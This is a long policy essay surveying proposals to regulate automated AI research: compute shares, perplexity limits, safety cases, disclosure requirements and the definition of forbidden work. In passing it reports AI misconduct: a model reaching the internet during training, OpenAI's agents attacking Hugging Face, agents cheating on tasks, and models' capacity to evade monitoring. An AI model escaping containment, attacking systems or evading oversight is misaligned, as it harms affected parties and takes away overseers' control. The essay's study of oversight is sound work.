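A limit set as a share of compute also allows more chips as the company grows. If the company bought another million chips, its 5% share would double to 100,000. Westover suggests a fixed cap instead, for example at 10% of the compute spending of late 2026. A fixed cap would become a smaller share of the company's compute as it grew, although better algorithms would still let researchers do more with the same chips.

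A customer share of 100% would amount to a pause, since any chip not serving customers would have to sit idle. The AI Futures Project recommends this as a stopgap because it is simple to enforce. Companies might generate training data in advance, and human researchers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

At 70%, the rule has a more serious loophole. A friendly outside company could buy access to a developer's model, use it to generate training data, and sell the data back to the developer. Every chip involved would count as serving a customer. A developer could also train its next model on records of customer use. The group would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. A statute would probably also have to stop two developers from renting models to each other for research. The compute share can be counted, but it works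 only alongside restrictions on particular activities, which somebody has to define and enforce.

### Publishing safety research so that nobody has to classify it

The AI Futures Project expects that most research will mix safety with capabilities, and that regulators will struggle to separate the two because companies know far more about the research than regulators do. It therefore wants inspectors to check whether a company has published its research, which is much easier than deciding what the research is for.

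This relies on the company's incentives. If a developer used its safety compute to find a better training method, it would pay the whole cost of the research and its competitors would get the method for free. It would do better to use that compute for real safety work and save its capabilities research for the 5% it could keep secret. A developer that cheated would have to do so in public, where other researchers could notice. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

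A company that had to publish everything might keep its best models and code out of safety experiments, some of which are useful only with them. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies used all of it on capabilities. Results would be public by default, and so would code, apart from exceptions approved beforehand for things like a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions. If the system produced useful safety work without much capabilities progress, the government could raise the share to 25%.

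Publication still leaves auditors with some judgment to exercise. They would be told to ensure that any capabilities progress became public, so they would have to recognize it when reviewing redaction requests. Publication also spreads any capabilities progress, including to China. The arrangement discourages companies from misusing their safety compute for private advantage, but it can't stop a genuine safety project from producing a discovery that speeds up everyone.

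The group considers another arrangement about as good as this one. Companies would not have to publish, but auditors would check that the work was really safety research and estimate how much the company's models would gain from it. That would protect trade secrets but bring back the classification problem that publication is meant to avoid.

### OpenAI's perplexity limit

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model text that it did not see in training and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The usual figure is the log-perplexity, or loss:

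loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A perfect predictor would score 0. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as developing a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

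Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a prediction loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4, which could reason usefully in writing, had a loss of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

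A perplexity limit is a model-based rule, so it avoids the question of how much of the research AI did. Developers can also measure loss throughout pretraining and stop before they reach the limit. Under a ban on superintelligence, they might find out that they had broken the law only after testing the finished model.

Altman and Brockman of OpenAI called for limits of this kind on November 30. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out that they named no number, deadline or referee, and gave the government no role. They want a common standard because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of them reached the internet during training, and admits that the 11-day pause made it less competitive. But agreements between competitors carry legal risk. That month, four paying subscribers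 sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed on a slowdown that would hold back their products. A limit set by statute would probably be easier to defend than an agreement between companies.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

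First, loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures comparing loss with Anthropic's internal version of a broad capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

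Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model. His third is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

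Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare across companies, so he proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan's figures are therefore evidence against using perplexity alone. The objection that companies could game the metric is harder to answer, because extra measurements help only if they are harder to manipulate than loss. Kaplan would also test finished models and their ability to evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up research, and combine these measures with a waiting period.

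### Limiting risk instead of speed

These quantities are proxies for risk, so a company could stay within every limit and still do something reckless, or exceed one while working safely. The main alternative is to limit the risk itself through safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were not convinced, the company would have to stop until it had dealt with their concerns.

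In its original proposals, the AI Futures Project called a well-run version of this the ideal regime. Assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would set a maximum. The group's example is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. With three companies, that is roughly 40% over a year and a half. The group admits that this is enormously high, and compares it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It assumed a 75% risk at full speed, and chose 1% as the level the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

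A risk limit would reward precautions that a compute share would not. A company could earn permission to continue by choosing a slower design whose reasoning people can read, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. A risk limit would also slow development most when the danger was greatest, whereas most of the time gained from a constant compute share comes early, when models are weaker.

Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgments while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and he expects companies to continue dangerous development with official approval. Regulators could also favor one company over another without anyone being able to prove it. Bribery is possible under a compute rule too, but the AI Futures Project thinks it would be easier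 to catch, because there is a definite answer to whether a company exceeded its share.

The blogger Zvi has a similar worry about the risk reports that Amodei wants to make mandatory. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game, and says that Anthropic already writes one safety framework for California's law and another that it actually uses.

Fist, Khan and colleagues combine the two approaches in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The government would first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past that threshold, it would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues remain unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. Their version would avoid costs until the threshold was reached,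 but someone would have to assess the risk to know when that had happened.

### The objection that China would catch up

An American law would bind only companies within its reach. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei himself warning that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

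Other estimates are close to his. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months, Amodei at six to twelve, and the AI Futures Project at four to eight. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts with a gap of about seven months between public releases and adds two, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months. The modeled delay from a 60-to-90-day waiting period, at most about five months, would be shorter than the gap in most of these estimates.

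The main reply is that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have less to copy. They learn from American models, partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. American companies have about 16 times as much compute, which by one estimate should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation lets Chinese companies recover about half of it. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, twice the MIRI drafters' estimate from 2025. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it.

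ChinaTalk is more optimistic about delaying public releases, since Chinese companies would then have to wait to learn from new models. That argument doesn't apply to waiting periods or model-age limits, which let companies sell a new model immediately. A Chinese developer with access could use the newest American model for its own research before the model's maker was allowed to.

Better protection against copying would also change how much a slowdown shortens the American lead. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, the lead should grow, but Chinese progress would depend less on American progress, so each month of slowdown would shorten the lead by closer to a full month.

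Qian doubts any lead would be large enough to settle the matter. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. Lifland accepts that the lead limits what one country can do. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the lead allows, and so would require an agreement with China.

### What a company would have to reveal

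An outsider can't count any of these things without some access to the company. For a waiting period or a model-age limit, the company would have to reveal when it finished training each model, including models it never released, and what it then used them for. The dates are simple to report, but the uses are harder because an auditor has to look at a model's activity and decide whether it counts as AI research. Amodei's plan would supply some of this information through embedded evaluators and through risk assessments at the start of training and internal deployment.

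A compute share requires the company to reveal how many chips it has and what it uses them for, and to provide evidence that its customers are real. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh, but would prefer auditors with extensive internal access. Devices that monitor network traffic could check the figures more directly, at some risk to customers' privacy. The safety research would be public.

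A perplexity limit requires the least information, only a score for each base model, though the scores would be hard to compare without a shared test. Disclosing even this much can put a company at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its figures gave competitors a clearer view of its position. Safety cases require the most information, because almost anything inside a company can affect its risk.

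Outsiders can currently check little about Anthropic's voluntary measures. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research during the 14 days. The blog's author still believes the company postponed the training run. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October before its public share sale, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk.

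## The case for regulating the company and requiring disclosure first

Bans, waiting periods and compute shares would all stop or slow a particular kind of work. Some writers would instead start by regulating the company. They doubt that lawmakers know enough about automated research to decide which parts to forbid, so they would first require the largest developers to explain what they are doing. They disagree about what should follow, and some would eventually accept a restriction on research.

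### Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument

In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based rules. They accept that laws often use a proxy for the danger they address, but argue that training compute becomes a worse proxy as training methods change, and that nobody can count it without making a series of arbitrary decisions. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and a statute has to specify whether the compute behind that data counts. Training runs also fail and restart. Some future models may go on learning after release, in which case all the compute that runs them might count as training.

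Their hardest example involves automated research. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a second model that falls below the threshold. A statute could cover the second model because the first helped to design it. But then someone would have to decide how much the first model contributed, how much the human researchers did, and whether the law also covers a third model that the second one helps to design. Waiting periods raise a similar difficulty, because they depend on knowing which models contributed to which.

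A law could target a dangerous property directly, such as a persistent tendency to deceive, instead of relying on the proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan advise against this for now. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and the worst ones may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A developer would also have a reason not to test for the property, since finding it would bring the company under the law. The bills that define superintelligence by its capabilities create the same incentive.

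Rules on use don't solve the problem either, in their view, because customers can't detect a flaw that arose in training. Such rules also reach a great many people. As worded, Texas bill HB 1709 might have required a business that advertised a job on social media to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decided who saw the advertisement.

Finally, some of the risk doesn't come from any one model. A company may guard a discovery so badly that a foreign government steals it, or secretly abolish an internal safety check. It may also own a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has such knowledge, and the two could be dangerous together.

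Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose the billion-dollar clause. It counts spending on any activity meant to develop or train models on broad data, with the express or foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human reasoning across many kinds of task. They expect this trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators without technical training can keep track of the companies. A developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. But banking and labor law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, the split would be easy to notice.

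They take no position on how heavy the duties should be. A light version would require a covered company to report on its training, safety tests and internal deployments. A stricter law might make it appoint a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or bring in independent auditors before risky decisions. The strictest version would resemble the supervision of nuclear power plants, with operating licenses and continuous inspections.

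Reporting by company also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and separately whenever it made a decision likely to increase capability a lot, whether it called the result a new model or an update. A waiting period can't avoid the question so easily, because it has to start on a particular date.

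This argument is about what should bring a developer under the law, and it leaves open what the law may then forbid. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to look at a developer's activities as a whole, and regulators who do so could still ban one of them. But they warn that lawmakers would struggle to describe dangerous algorithms in advance, and that describing them might reveal valuable secrets to a foreign rival. Both are serious problems for the MIRI draft's list of restricted research.

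Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that their approach may cover too few developers. If dangerous capabilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, a billion-dollar trigger would miss those companies, and they say they don't have a very good answer to this problem.

### Ball on AI that improves AI

Ball applied this thinking to automated research in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He would require companies to show that they follow their published safety policies, and independent private bodies would check. He would not have the government write substantive safety standards yet.

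His example is an early dispute under California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish such policies and follow them. Within 24 hours of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused the company of breaking the law. Ball took no side on the accusation. He was bothered that people had to argue about it on the internet because no trusted institution could settle it. Safety policies deal with technology that changes quickly, so he expects them to contain ambiguities. Government standards written at the same time would contain them too, and a company that misread one could face a penalty.

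Ball compares the missing institution to financial auditing, which lets investors trust a company's accounts. Early drafts of the California and New York laws required audits, but legislators removed the requirement, and Ball thinks this was probably for the better. The drafts had not settled who would qualify as an auditor or who would check the auditors. He expected the time for independent verification to come within a year or two.

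The verifiers would report, publicly and privately, on whether developers kept their safety and security commitments. They could also tell the government what automated research meant for jobs, competition among developers and national security. As they gained experience, they could help industry write technical standards, so substantive rules would follow from the checking.

Ball's institutional ideas were older. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed letting developers opt in to certification by private bodies under government oversight. In return, the law would protect them from liability when customers misused their models. In an April 2026 article, *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball rejected a licensing agency because he thought the risks of a general-purpose technology were too varied for one body to handle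 and the agency would concentrate too much power. But he also thought that leaving AI alone was unlikely to work.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to schemes in which private verifiers compete to certify the developers who pay them. It recommends compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by underestimating it. Ball had listed industry capture among the ways his plan could fail, and had suggested that insurers might make verification a condition of cover. But his plan leaves insurance optional, and a developer confident that it won't lose a lawsuit has little reason to buy any.

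By November 2026 Ball had joined OpenAI. Writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, he distinguished two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making better versions of itself, as when railroads carried the materials for laying more railroads. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion.

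He supports laws to keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". He opposes a ban on using AI as an input to AI research, because the same capabilities that raise the danger could also yield medicines and materials, and because every frontier developer's safety plan relies on AI to monitor agents and do safety research. Yet he also thinks weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year than anything so far, and significantly greater risks. He would therefore require the largest companies to:

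- host outside evaluators inside their development teams;
- publish worrying incidents of misalignment or loss of control, even those that did no harm;
- maintain rigorous cybersecurity;
- be open about their safety practices and undergo audits of whether they follow them.

Anthropic's August figures fit his reading, since people were still involved in all the measured work. But his line would be hard to apply, because a supervisor who approves nearly everything has control only in name. A law protecting actual control would need someone to watch how people supervise the agents, and an embedded evaluator is the obvious candidate. The argument deserves close examination because Ball now works for a company that a ban on weak recursion would restrict, though he favored disclosure and outside checks long before he took the job.

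According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball expects developers to make more and more of their most important decisions, on internal deployment and recursive self-improvement, before any public release. A law that applies only at public release would come too late for those decisions, while one that applies to the company itself would already be in force.

### The Institute for Progress plan

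The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes preparing restrictions on research now but using them only if the danger becomes clear. It published its plan in August 2026 in response to the AI employees' letter about pacing. It found good evidence that companies were rapidly automating their research, but mixed evidence that this was speeding up AI progress. At the time, Anthropic's own tests showed an acceleration, but Epoch AI's independent tests did not. METR's later findings at Anthropic have strengthened the case, at least for that company.

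Under Fist and colleagues' plan, a company that crossed a set risk threshold would get incentives to move resources out of its riskiest automated research. The chips would keep running, for customers or safety work, and IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster than it did in 2026. The plan resembles the AI Futures Project's compute shares, but those would apply whether or not anyone had shown a danger.

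The threshold is partly meant to win political agreement. Many disagreements about slowing AI come from different predictions about how far automation will go. Someone who doubts that research will ever run at a dangerous speed gives up little by agreeing to a rule that applies only at that speed. IFP also wants any measure to do little harm if the fears prove wrong, to avoid penalizing the more cautious companies and countries, and to create no regulatory body that others could easily misuse.

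IFP does not say where the thresholds should be. It leaves open whether to restrict research above a certain speed or research aimed at particular capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would work on that question, and IFP wants it to receive at least $84 million a year. CAISI's guidelines would also cover how closely people should supervise automated research and how a company should divide resources between capabilities and safety. IFP does not ask anyone to commit to following the guidelines, because it thinks their main value is in making government and industry plan ahead.

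The plan begins with transparency. IFP recommends that developers share five categories of information:

- the science of AI progress, including how internal models perform on long and messy tasks and how much better data, algorithms or reinforcement learning each contribute;
- how well AI performs the parts of AI research, such as debugging, running experiments and choosing which ideas to test;
- how far each company has automated its research, including which tasks it delegates, how often people review the work, how it divides its compute and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones;
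- how it manages the risks, and what incidents have occurred;
- the documents that describe how its models should behave.

IFP favors public release by default, except for sensitive material such as breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. Under its plan, companies would share the first three categories voluntarily, under pressure from their employees and industry bodies, while Congress would legislate on risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents on model behavior.

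IFP points to three bills that already contain much of this. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers or legal violations. None of these bills covers model-behavior documents, so IFP wants new legislation for those.

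Making only some disclosures compulsory causes problems for the rest of the plan. A threshold for automated research would presumably depend on how much of the work AI does and how quickly models are improving, both of which companies could keep private. Fist and colleagues consider the commercial and geopolitical objections to publishing such facts manageable, but they advise against a legal mandate. The incident bill would fill part of the gap, as would IFP's proposal to station CAISI staff inside frontier developers, provided the companies had to admit them. Without a power to compel disclosure or access, the government would have to rely on each company to report that it had passed the threshold.

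### Punishing harm and leaving development alone

A more skeptical view is that the law should not regulate AI development at all. Sam Raus, a conservative commentator, argued in September 2026 that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that a ban would stop models from improving. He would enforce existing laws against fraud, network break-ins and intellectual property theft when an AI system commits them, and add narrow rules where those laws fall short.

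An advantage of this approach is that courts know what fraud is. Raus's main example, the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, shows its weakness. The models involved were unreleased, and IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's reporting law would have required OpenAI to disclose what happened. Prosecutors can't enforce hacking laws against incidents they never hear about, so even this approach needs some disclosure. It also takes effect after the harm, so it is poorly suited to a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

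Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the Department of Energy, makes a more developed argument in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders but doubts, for three reasons, that they can restrain development at the global frontier.

The first is verification. Nuclear weapons programs need enrichment plants and scarce materials, and even biological weapons leave some traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences, but AI training uses ordinary data centers and published methods. Koonin also expects countries to break burdensome agreements, as many have with climate targets, and the temptation is greater when they could gain military power. He thinks voters would not tolerate long restraint on a technology that improves diagnoses and crop yields.

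The first argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. Koonin writes that a bedroom could be a laboratory, but Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, found that states could probably verify rules on AI development in data centers, although some agreements would need major investment in new infrastructure. The argument about self-interest is harder to answer, and it applies to any slowdown that outlasts the American lead.

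Neither argument shows that an American law would fail against American companies. Koonin in fact wants frontier developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body see them in confidence. He praises bank-style supervision, in which officials can require fixes before a problem becomes a crisis. But he insists that this would not amount to control over AI worldwide, and he warns that a company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or release its models openly.

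### Whether disclosure should come first

Although these writers disagree about a great deal, nearly all of them want to know more before they forbid anything. One reason is that a threshold chosen without enough information is likely to be wrong, as the history of compute limits suggests. Another is that developers may look harder for dangers, and talk about them more freely, when reporting them doesn't stop their work. This second benefit may not last, because companies have a reason to report less once they expect regulators to use their reports to set future limits.

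Disclosure rules may also be easier to pass. President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and a bill needs 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to survive a veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that incident reporting and whistleblower protection might win majorities that large, but he doubts that strong standalone legislation would.

The case for compulsory disclosure is much stronger than the case for voluntary disclosure. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the METR assessment and then redacted it. The company chose both its examiner and what the public could read. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, says more generally that developers' reports on themselves do not replace outside oversight.

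Supporters of a ban reply that even perfect reports would not stop AI development. Andrea Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down would not reduce the threat of extinction. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* says export controls and testing before release are far too little, and warns that time to act is running out.

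Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains why waiting for evidence might fail. If AI speeds up its own development, each new model may be a much larger advance on the last. Society would then have no chance to learn from the damage from moderately powerful systems before facing very powerful ones. The evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive together with the system the restriction was meant to prevent.

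Events in November 2026 support part of this reply. Ball reports that Anthropic told investors, in an amended filing for its share sale, that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Securities law, which applies to companies whatever they make, produced the kind of early warning that advocates of disclosure want. But no American law limits research once a company reaches that point.

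Those who favor disclosure first reply that governments need a way to monitor AI development before they can slow it. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, likens proposals such as IFP's to fitting a car with sensors and pedals, so that the industry can slow down in a crisis. A ban also requires monitoring, since someone has to check whether companies are obeying it. This is a good reason to build the reporting system whether or not one supports a ban.

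The case for requiring disclosure first doesn't show that restrictions should wait until the disclosure system is finished. Under IFP's plan, passing a threshold would only lead the government to consider moving resources, and the research could continue while officials decided. Congress could instead pass reporting duties that begin at once, together with a limit that takes effect automatically when a company reaches a stated level of automation. The first threshold would probably be crude, but for anyone who takes Forethought's scenario seriously, a crude limit already in law is safer than a better one that Congress has yet to debate. An agency would need the power to correct the threshold.

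### Where the two approaches meet

Most proposals already combine restrictions on activities with regulation of companies. Amodei's waiting period concerns a particular use of new models, but it binds companies that train frontier models, and Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that it comes with four other rules. The AI Futures Project's compute shares apply to frontier developers, and Khanna's agency would concentrate on four named companies. The MIRI draft is the main exception, since its ban on certain research would apply to everyone.

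Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest their own mixture, in which any developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations would come under company-wide rules. An activity restriction could be one of those rules. The company's size would then determine which developers the law covers, the restriction would define what they may not do, and reports and evaluators would provide the evidence.

An imprecise definition also causes fewer problems when the rules cover only a few companies. Five to ten large developers with supervisors on site can ask whether their next experiment is legal, and the answers would gradually clarify the definition. A regulator couldn't do the same for thousands of independent researchers. But as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, a small company that found a much cheaper way to automate research could use it without reporting to anyone.

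## Can the forbidden activity be defined?

A supervisor inside a company can settle doubtful cases as they come up, but needs a definition to apply. Drafters can define forbidden work with a list of acts, a general standard or a proxy.

The research article in the MIRI draft is a list of acts, and so is the part of Khanna's plan that would punish employees for disabling logs or kill switches. Lists give people fair warning of what they may not do, but drafters can only list methods they know about. A list written in early 2024 might have described large pretraining runs in detail but left out reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which helped produce o1 that September. A list can also prohibit harmless work, because an entry such as "improving training code" covers routine bug fixes as well as breakthroughs.

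A general standard describes the result that worries the drafters and leaves regulators and courts to apply it. The British bill does this by defining superintelligence in terms of its power over human authorities. Its treatment of precursors is even broader. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes these as any resources or inputs that developers could use to build such a system, which, read literally, includes electricity. A court would presumably read it more narrowly, but a developer would have to guess how narrowly. Standards can cover methods that nobody has invented yet, but they also lead cautious companies to give up harmless work and let bold ones decide that the standard doesn't apply to them.

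With a proxy, a company can check in advance whether it complies. But the proxy only roughly tracks the danger. A model is no safer the day after its waiting period ends than the day before, and a brilliant idea that needs few chips uses little of a compute share.

Bills often mix these methods. In the Sanders–Casar bill, a general standard defines superintelligence and a compute count determines which systems the pause covers.

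### One week at a frontier developer

Suppose a developer finished training its newest model 30 days ago, and the model's agents do six jobs this week:

- They speed up the low-level code that runs the company's models on its chips.
- They filter the text on which the next model will train.
- They find out why a training run crashed, and fix it.
- They write worked examples for the next model to learn from.
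- They receive a broad goal, then design and run experiments for several days with nobody watching.
- They build a safety monitor that catches other agents cheating on tasks. Researchers also use its verdicts to train the next model, which becomes more capable as a result.

An employee requests each job and checks and approves every result except those of the experiments. All of this is plausible, since *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) cites existing systems that do machine learning engineering, write chip code, discover algorithms and design the software around an agent.

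The table applies four rules to these jobs. One bans AI that improves itself "without human input", as Common Dreams described Khanna's plan. Another bans human-level AI, based on the early summary by Sanders and Casar. The other two are a 60-day version of Amodei's waiting period and the AI Futures Project's 5% limit on the share of compute used for capabilities work.

| Job | Ban on self-improvement without human input | Ban on human-level AI | 60-day waiting period | Compute share |
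|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up chip code | Legal | Depends on the model | Illegal if meant for training future models | Counts toward the 5% |
| Filtering training data | Legal | Depends on the model | Illegal if meant to raise quality, legal if meant to remove dangerous material | Counts toward the 5%, unless it is published safety research |
| Debugging a training run | Legal | Depends on the model | Probably illegal | Counts toward the 5%, but uses little |
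| Writing training examples | Legal | Depends on the model | Illegal if meant to raise capabilities | Counts toward the 5% |
| Unsupervised experiments | Probably illegal | Depends on the model | Illegal if they aim at capabilities | Counts toward the 5%, unless they are published safety research |
| Building the safety monitor | Legal | Depends on the model | Depends on how the exemption treats mixed work | Counts as safety research if published |
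| **What an inspector must find out** | Who directed and checked the work | How the model performs in tests | When training ended, which model did the work and why | Total compute, and how much each job used |

The ban on self-improvement without human input misses the most activity. It looks as if only the unsupervised experiments would be illegal, and the company could probably make those legal by having somebody sign the plan beforehand. Yet the training examples may matter just as much as the experiments, since they pass the new model's skills directly to its successor.

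A more technical definition of recursion would still leave room for dispute. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* counts AI as recursively self-improving only if it improves the research process itself, not just the products of research, such as training efficiency. On that definition, speeding up the chip code isn't recursive. But faster chip code also speeds up the agents' next experiments, so a company and a regulator could argue for a long time about whether it counts.

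The ban on human-level AI treats every job the same way because it depends only on the model's level. If the model is below human level, its agents may experiment on their own until they produce one that reaches it. If the model is already at human level, the company broke the law by training it, and even the bug fix uses an illegal system. The narrower definition in the introduced bill changes the threshold, but the ban still depends on the model rather than the work.

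The waiting period blocks some harmless work. Fixing a bug only returns a training run to its planned course, but it arguably makes a future model more capable, because a crashed run produces no model. Blocking such fixes does little harm, since an older model or a person can make them instead. The chip code is harder to classify because the same code can serve customers and train models. A company could have its new model speed up the code for customers during the wait, then use the faster code for training as well. A statute would need a rule for permitted work whose results later help with forbidden work.

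Under the compute share, nobody has to decide which capabilities job is the most dangerous, because they all count toward the same 5% limit. A chip used for debugging therefore counts the same as one used for unsupervised experiments. The rule also doesn't account for how much each chip achieves. In the earlier example of a company with a million chips, 50,000 could work on capabilities. If the agents doubled the speed of the code, those chips would do the work of 100,000 and the company would still be within its limit.

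An outsider could fill in almost none of this table. Only the company knows who checked the agents' work, which model did each job, when that model finished training and how many chips it used. Outsiders can test a released model for human-level ability, but not one the company keeps to itself. They can see whether the company published its safety monitor, but not how much compute went into it.

The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would fill one of these gaps. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, federal evaluators could request a company's estimates of how much AI-driven development happens without human review, and the methods behind them. These estimates would help an inspector apply the ban on self-improvement without human input, but they wouldn't reveal training dates or the division of compute.

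### What counts as human input

"Human input" could mean anything from a signature to close direction. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West, issued a statement against letting AI systems copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and assist. Assistance is the stricter requirement, because someone has to contribute to the work rather than just approve it.

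*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that approval is meaningless if the person doesn't understand what they are approving. Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026. People supervised that work, but they could have done so without understanding the results. The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who admits to barely looking at raw code anymore.

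Under the proposal, independent auditors inside the company would choose a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model trains, and question the people responsible for it, much as in a thesis defense. The team would have to answer without help from AI. Together, its members would need a thorough understanding of the design and how it works in practice, and a good familiarity with the findings. They wouldn't have to explain why the model behaves as it does internally beyond what the field understands. If they failed, work on that contribution and any release that depended on it would stop until they had fixed the problem.

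In the example, auditors could question the team about the unsupervised experiments. If its members could explain the design and the results, the work could continue, however long the agents had run alone. Approving work without understanding it would no longer be enough, and auditors could test for "human input". But they would see only a sample of the work and would have to rely on judgment to grade it, and a team can fully understand an experiment that is still dangerous. The audits would slow research only by the time people needed to understand it.

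### What AI researchers think of red lines

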